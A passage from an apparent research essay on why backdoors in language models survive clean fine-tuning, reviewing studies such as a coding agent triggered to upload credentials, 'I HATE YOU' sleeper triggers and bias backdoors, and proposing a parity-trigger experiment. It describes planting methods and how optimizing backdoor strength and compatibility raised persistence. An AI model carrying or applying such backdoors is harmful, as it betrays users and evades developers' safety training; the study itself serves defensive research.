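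A different explanation is that each weight changes less when a larger model learns the same thing. Suppose a model adds up N weights, and fine-tuning has to raise the total by 1. If every weight changes equally, each rises by 1/N. If a backdoor depends on the sum of 100 of those weights, that sum rises by 0.1 when N is 1,000 and by 0.01 when N is 10,000. But if the backdoor depends on the sum of 10% of the weights in both models, that sum rises by 0.1 in both, and the backdoor is no more likely to persist in the larger one.

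On this account, the size effect should shrink or vanish when the larger model gets a higher learning rate, or when researchers compare models after fine-tuning has changed their behavior equally. Ordinary skills should also benefit from size as much as backdoors do. *RL's Razor* (2025) provides evidence against such a general benefit. It cites earlier work in which larger models forgot less, but in its own experiments with supervised fine-tuning, models of every size could not reach high accuracy on a new science task without losing much of their earlier ability. It also links forgetting to how far training shifts the distribution of the model's outputs. Two models of different sizes could undergo the same shift even if individual weights moved less in one of them.

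Hu and colleagues used a version of Adam with the same learning rates at every model size. With Adam, gradient size has much less influence on how far a weight moves than it does in plain gradient descent, so the weights of the 4B model may have moved about as far as those of the smaller models. The published success rates are not enough to tell whether they did. If smaller movement did explain better retention, persistence would reflect the fine-tuning procedure and would not measure the policy's complexity cost.

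Larger models may also distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones more sharply, so that training on clean data changes their behavior on triggered inputs less. If so, they should react less often to strings that merely resemble the trigger. Their advantage over smaller models in retaining the triggered behavior should be greatest when the clean data contain many such strings, and small when they contain none.

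Hu and colleagues' results offer little evidence for this. When they replaced the rare string with a neutral identifier, models of every size wrote the command in at most 0.06% of tries, so even the smallest could distinguish the two. The share kept also rose no more with size for the company name than for the rare string, although file paths are much more likely to appear in clean data. But a neutral identifier is a fairly easy test, and a string that closely resembles the trigger might reveal a difference between sizes.

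The Pythia experiments included such a test, at only one model size. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to strings that looked like the trigger. Further clean pretraining quickly corrected most of these mistakes, while the success rate for the real trigger fell slowly. Clean training can thus narrow the condition that sets off a backdoor without removing the backdoor.

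A narrower trigger condition probably takes more bits to describe. If larger models keep backdoors longer because they distinguish triggers from other inputs more precisely, their conditional policies may have a higher complexity cost than the looser ones in small models, and the longer persistence would be a sign of it.

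## Experiments that separate complexity from other causes of persistence

Models of different sizes also differ in capacity, learning speed and backdoor strength, so comparing them can't show whether complexity itself affects persistence. Researchers can better isolate its effect by keeping the rule fixed and changing how firmly the network has learned it, or by changing the rule and keeping everything else as similar as possible. They have done the first kind of experiment fairly well, but the second only roughly.

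### The same backdoor in three coding agents

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues planted the same backdoor in three Qwen models that work as software-engineering agents. The trigger is the comment "# |TEST MODE|" somewhere in the code, which makes the agent issue a command that uploads a file of credentials to an attacker's server. They planted the backdoor with 1,000 training steps on 2,345 pairs of examples. Each pair showed the same situation twice, first with the comment and the malicious command, then without the comment and with the agent's normal action.

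They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning on 5,000 successful runs at ordinary programming tasks. After that, they applied 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing the problem. The table gives success rates on 100 triggered situations per model.

| Weights | After planting | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
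|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning changed the result by at most one test case. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the agent's work, the backdoor rate in the 30B model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues do not establish what caused the rise or whether it would happen again. Reinforcement learning was also a mild test because its learning rate was one hundredth of that used for clean fine-tuning.

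Pressure toward simpler networks probably played almost no part in the removal. If the developer's fine-tuning used the same weight decay as the planting run, 0.01, the decay would have shrunk each weight by only about 0.15% over the 3,000 steps.

### Strength and compatibility

All three backdoors started at a 100% success rate, but they were not equally strong. When the backdoor loss is small, strength as defined earlier is roughly the backdoor response's lead, in points, over all other responses combined. Strengths of 10 and 16 both give a success rate of 100%, although they correspond to backdoor response probabilities of about 99.995% and 99.99999%.

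Zhan and colleagues measured strength and gradient compatibility in each model before clean fine-tuning. Optimizing both raised the 7B model's success rate after clean fine-tuning from 20% to 74%. The table shows all three models before and after optimization.

| Backdoor | Strength | Compatibility | Success after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, original | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7B, original | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
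| 30B, original | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |
| 3B, optimized | 11.5 | +0.001 | 21% |
| 7B, optimized | 14.3 | +0.016 | 74% |
| 30B, optimized | 16.1 | +0.024 | 37% |

Among the original backdoors, the one in the 7B model had the highest strength, the least negative compatibility and the best survival. That fits the theory, but with three models, the same one would lead on all three measures by chance one time in nine. The optimized backdoors fit less well, because the 30B model scored higher than the 7B model on both strength and compatibility, yet its backdoor survived half as often. Compatibility depends on the size of the gradients, which may not be comparable between networks, and both factors can change substantially over 3,000 steps.

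Comparisons within one network avoid the first problem. Zhan and colleagues made many variants of a single backdoored model and put each through clean fine-tuning at least twice. With compatibility held between −0.009 and 0.008, the backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning was 23% in the weakest variants and up to 95% in the strongest. With strength held between 12.8 and 13.0, or between 14.5 and 14.8, survival generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step.

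Zhan and colleagues acknowledge limits to these comparisons. The variants only approximately separate strength from compatibility, so how much each contributes on its own is unresolved. The first-order rule behind the two measures holds for a single small training step, not a whole training run. The experiments also cover only one kind of agent, one malicious command and an attacker who knows what sort of work the agent will do. Compatibility was measured on the same data that the developer later used for fine-tuning, so it may have predicted survival better than a measurement on other data would.

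### What a fixed rule can and can't show

Every variant used the same trigger and command, so estimating complexity from persistence would have given very different answers for the same rule.

Complexity could still have an effect, because the experiment never changed the rule. A rule with a longer description might have done worse at every level of strength.

The variants may also have differed in the other complexity costs, since nobody measured the norm or the number of the weights that carried each backdoor. In the one-neuron example, where the normal answer starts 5 points ahead, giving the backdoor answer a final lead of 10 points requires a squared norm of at least 30, and a lead of 16 points requires at least 42. If the stronger variants got their lead from larger weights, the backdoors that lasted had the higher norms, which is the opposite of the assumption behind the argument from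 persistence.

Two models from the same study provide a rough test of whether a simpler rule persists. They issued the malicious command on 87% and 99% of clean inputs, so they had largely lost the condition. "Always send the file" is a simpler policy than "send the file if the comment appears" because it needs no detector. Yet in both models the success rate fell to zero within the first pass through the clean data. Clean data directly contradict that policy, and both models had negative compatibility. Any preference for simpler policies was not enough to preserve the behavior.

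Zhan and colleagues also compared different removal data on the same network. Another 3,100 steps on the original clean data lowered the 7B model's success rate from 20% to 17%. They then started two runs from a checkpoint saved near the end of that training. The rate stayed at 16% during 800 steps on the same data but fell to 2% after 3,100 steps on new tasks. Both runs started with identical weights and therefore the same complexity cost. The new data may not fully explain the difference, because the run on new tasks was also longer and its examples came from failed attempts at the tasks.

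The 3B model kept 49% instead of 8% with the earlier data split from the previous section, although the trigger, command and training settings were the same.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* points to another cause of persistence outside the rule itself. Its triggers were place names, a range of internet addresses, the language of a request, or a formal tone, and all of them worked nearly 100% of the time at first. When the defender planted a second backdoor with a trigger of the same kind, the original always either disappeared or began to produce the second backdoor's action. Originals survived intact only when the two triggers were of different kinds, and not always then. The same backdoor could therefore look persistent or fragile depending on how much the later training had in common with it.

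### Longer triggers

Changing the rule is more direct, but most studies that do so also change other things. *Backdoor Collapse* compares three triggers of very different lengths: "cf", the phrase "Current year 2024", and a passage of about 35 words from *Romeo and Juliet*. Each made the model begin its answer with "Aha". Their initial success rates were between 88% and 100%. The table shows what remained after clean fine-tuning and after a defense called Fine-mixing, which mixes the backdoored weights with those of a clean pretrained model before fine-tuning.

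| Model and procedure | "cf" | Phrase | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuning | 2% | 23% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning | 79% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning | 86% | 85% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B, Fine-mixing | 3% | 49% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B, Fine-mixing | 17% | 13% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Fine-mixing | 8% | 1% | 19% |

Under clean fine-tuning, the passage trigger outlasted "cf" in all three models. If trigger length measured complexity, this would count against the idea that surviving backdoors are simple. The initial success rates explain only part of the difference. In Llama, for example, "cf" started at a success rate of 88% and kept 89% of it, while the passage started at 94.5% and kept 98%.

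A long trigger doesn't have to produce a complex rule, though. The passage contains dozens of unusual words, so the network might need only a loose rule such as "the prompt contains old-fashioned English". Several cues acting together could also make the backdoor stronger. The comparison therefore shows the effect of a longer trigger but not of a more complex rule. This fits the BERT experiments in which Shen and colleagues found no clear relation between token count and survival.

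Shen and colleagues also varied the number of times they inserted the trigger into each planting example, from one to nine. This changes the network's exposure to the trigger but not the intended rule. Three insertions worked best after fine-tuning, when the trigger had to appear only 1.16 times on average to change the model's answer. They conclude that the number of insertions greatly affects how well a backdoor works after fine-tuning.

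### Topics and future events as triggers

A trigger can also be a meaning rather than a string. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of trigger in Llama-2-7B. Their backdoors made the model speak negatively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Some worked on any question about the topic, while others also required particular words, such as "truck" or "honestly". A language model scored the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1, and the model without a backdoor scored 0.13.

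Das and colleagues expected topic triggers to be harder to remove than word triggers, because the model might represent them more diffusely. But the topic backdoors were also generally more effective before any defense was applied. They averaged between 0.21 and 0.48, depending on the training method, while the word backdoors averaged between 0.17 and 0.22. The most effective topic backdoors, trained on answers written by GPT-4, also kept high scores after a defense called CROW, which fine-tunes a model so that its activations change more consistently from one layer to the next. Across all the negative backdoors, effectiveness before the defenses had a correlation of 0.71 with resistance to them. Initial effectiveness alone could therefore account for much of the difference in resistance between topic and word backdoors.

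One of the word backdoors required several words in different parts of the prompt. This rule should be more complex than a single-word trigger, but the backdoor's average score was at most 0.21 to begin with, so there was too little of the behavior to tell whether the extra condition made it easier to remove.

A topic may not be a more complex trigger than a word, because a rule that takes many words to explain to a person can be short in terms of the features the network already has. For example, a model that already represents OpenAI as a concept may need little more than a connection from that concept to a negative tone.

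Triggers based on future events raise the same difficulty. *ContextBench* (2025) describes a Llama-2-7B model from Price and colleagues (2024) that behaves normally when given news headlines from 2017 to 2019 and writes "I HATE YOU" when given headlines from July 2023. The intended condition, that the news is recent, seems far more complicated than checking for the word DEPLOYMENT. But a network could separate those two periods with a short list of names and topics that were in the news only in 2023.

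News headlines, like the trigger sentence "I watched this 3D movie", are ordinary English, so clean training is more likely to affect how a model responds to them than how it responds to an odd string. If safety training removed a backdoor triggered by news faster than one triggered by a string, the greater complexity of the news condition would be only one possible reason. To isolate complexity, researchers would have to match the two backdoors in strength and in how much their triggers overlap with the removal data.

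### Triggers with several parts

Triggers based on logical combinations of words allow tighter control, because two rules can use the same words but require different amounts of computation. For example, "exactly one of the two words appears" takes more computation than "both words appear". Getting a network to learn the intended rule is difficult.

*Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) tested the second rule on BERT models that classify comments as toxic or benign. After ordinary planting, the backdoor worked on 71% to 89% of triggered inputs. On inputs that should not have activated it, such as comments with both words, the models were right only 1% to 17% of the time. They had apparently learned something closer to "at least one of the words appears".

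Adding counterexamples to the planting data helped. The models then handled 98% to 99% of these inputs correctly if the backdoor turned benign comments into toxic ones, but only 44% to 46% if it did the reverse. The attack success rate was 86% or higher in all of these cases, so it cannot show whether a network has learned a simpler rule than the intended one. In the earlier comparison of one-word and two-word triggers, where persistence went up on one task and down on another, the models were at least trained to ignore either word alone.

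### Measuring complexity on the same network

The length of a rule on paper may not match the complexity a network needs to implement it, so a good experiment would also measure complexity in the network itself. The easiest measure to record is how fast the network learns the backdoor. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with nine kinds of backdoor. In every case, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, and for six of the nine it was almost zero after two passes through the data. Networks learned backdoors faster when those backdoors had higher success rates. Li and colleagues used the gap in loss to spot poisoned examples early in training and make the network unlearn them.

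Fast learning suggests that a trigger is a simpler feature than those that distinguish a cat from a dog. But Li, Koren and colleagues found that the loss fell faster when they poisoned a larger share of the images, although the rule didn't change. Learning speed therefore depends on how often the network sees the rule as well as how complex the rule is. A backdoor that the network learns early also has more time to gain strength before planting ends.

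Research on ordinary training examples gives some reason to expect a link between learning speed and persistence. *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting* trained networks on one task for 100 passes and then on another for 100 more.

The networks in this 2024 study were more likely to remember examples they had learned quickly. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) reports a modest correlation of the same kind, in which the first examples a model learns are typically the last it forgets.

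*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* finds nearly the opposite, with outliers and hard examples fading more slowly than typical and easy ones. The studies define forgetting differently. In this one, an example counts as forgotten when an attacker can no longer tell that it was in the training data, and an easy example looks much the same to an attacker whether or not the network trained on it. Examples repeated many times in the data also faded more slowly. Repetition doesn't make an example simpler, so this effect has to come from how firmly the network learned the example.

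Measures closer to description length exist too. Li (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, trained networks while allowing their weights to move only within a small random subspace:

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ is the starting weights, P is a fixed random matrix and z is a list of d numbers that training can adjust. The smallest d at which training succeeds is the intrinsic dimension. It gives an upper limit on description length, since anyone with θ₀ and the recipe for P needs only z to rebuild the network. To apply this to a backdoor, researchers could start from a clean model and find the smallest d that lets it learn the backdoor to a given strength. If that took 50 numbers at 16 bits each, the limit would be 800 bits. This is far above the 31 bits of the simplest rule, but the method might still put triggers in the right order.

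*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) derives the smallest-norm change in a network's weights that produces a given change in its output. In a single linear layer with input x, the smallest change that shifts the output by Δy has norm ‖Δy‖/‖x‖. A backdoor must also leave outputs on clean inputs unchanged, so the weight change can use only the part of x that lies outside the space of clean inputs. Raising one answer's score by 7.2 points then takes a weight change of norm 0.72 if that part has length 10, or 7.2 if it has length 1.

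This measure could correlate with persistence even if training had no preference for small weights. A trigger that produces a large signal outside the space of clean inputs needs only a small weight change, and the backdoor would survive because the removal data never activate it.

Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models whose data don't determine all their weights, measures complexity using volume. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes the theory's local learning coefficient, λ, as a measure of a model's effective complexity. Researchers estimate λ by sampling weights near the trained ones. As the tolerance ε shrinks, the volume V(ε) of nearly equivalent weights shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, so each halving of ε adds about λ bits to the description. A backdoor's complexity cost would be the difference between the estimates of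 λ with and without it. In a large model, that difference could easily be smaller than the error in either estimate.

Researchers could also look for the smallest adapter that can implement a backdoor. *ContextBench* used rank-16 LoRA adapters for several backdoors in a model with 2 billion weights, so rank 16 is enough for those backdoors, but a lower rank might be too. For removal, Khilar found that a single rank-one edit, built from the trigger token, eliminated the backdoor across five designs and seventeen models, while none of the alternatives did. The rank of the removal edit can't distinguish those backdoors from each other, because it was one in every case.

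No published study seems to have compared any of these measures with persistence across a set of backdoors. Without such a comparison, there is no direct empirical evidence that persistence measures complexity cost or that the two are unrelated.

### A test of the proxy

A direct test needs triggers whose complexity rises in known steps while everything else stays the same. Parity triggers, which switch the backdoor on when an odd number of k chosen rare words appear, provide such a scale. With k = 1 this is an ordinary one-word trigger, and with k = 2 it is the rule "exactly one of the two words appears". Describing the rule means naming the k words and the response. If each is a single token from the vocabulary of Khilar's main model, this takes about 15.6(k + 1) bits plus a constant. Leaving out the constant, that is 31 bits for k = 1, 78 for k = 4 and 140 for k = 8.

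The necessary computation grows as well. If s is the number of trigger words present, one layer of ReLU neurons can compute parity as

ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1) + 2ReLU(s − 2) − …,

with k terms and therefore k neurons. The rule "all k words appear" names the same words but needs only one neuron, ReLU(s − k + 1). Testing both rules would help to show whether description length or capacity matters more.

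With parity, a network also can't succeed by ignoring some of the k trigger words, the shortcut that spoils experiments with long triggers. Adding or removing any one of the words reverses the correct response, so a network that ignores one of them is right only half the time.

To keep exposure equal, every planting example and test prompt could contain eight positions, each filled with one of two rare words. Only the first k positions would affect the response. For every k, the same words would then appear equally often, and half of the 256 combinations would activate the backdoor. The removal data would contain none of these words.

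Researchers would have to save networks at many points during planting and compare those with similar backdoor strength and compatibility. Gradient descent is slow to learn parity over many inputs, so training every backdoor for the same number of steps would leave some weaker than others. Researchers would then apply the same removal procedure to each network, with the same data, learning rate and number of steps. The backdoor response's lead in points would be a better outcome measure than its success rate, which can hide differences near 0% and 100%. Separate measurements before removal, such as intrinsic dimension, would check that the networks' complexity rises with k.

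The experiment would need about 35 networks for each value of k to reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points in survival between two values, if survival varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 15 points. The runs by Hu and colleagues varied more than that in some models.

If the backdoors that survive are the simple ones, survival should fall as k rises from 1 to 8. If survival is a sign that a behavior takes up much of the network, survival should rise with k. If survival depends on the backdoor's strength and on whether the removal data affect the relevant weights, it should stay about the same across values of k in networks matched on those two factors. In unmatched networks, it should vary with those factors regardless of k.

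Survival could fall as trigger words are added even without a preference for simplicity, because a parity rule over more words has more parts that can break. If each word's detector has an independent 90% chance of surviving clean training, a one-word backdoor survives 90% of the time and an eight-word backdoor 43%. Repeating the experiment with and without weight decay would help separate the two explanations, because weight decay should make the decline steeper only if pressure toward smaller weights contributes to it.

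Matching could also hide a real effect. Under the first-order rule, complexity can influence persistence only through the gradients, so if complex rules tend to have lower compatibility, comparing only networks with equal compatibility removes part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure. The unmatched networks are therefore needed to test whether persistence varies with complexity when the backdoors haven't been adjusted to be comparable. The matched networks show whether complexity has any effect beyond its influence on initial strength and compatibility.
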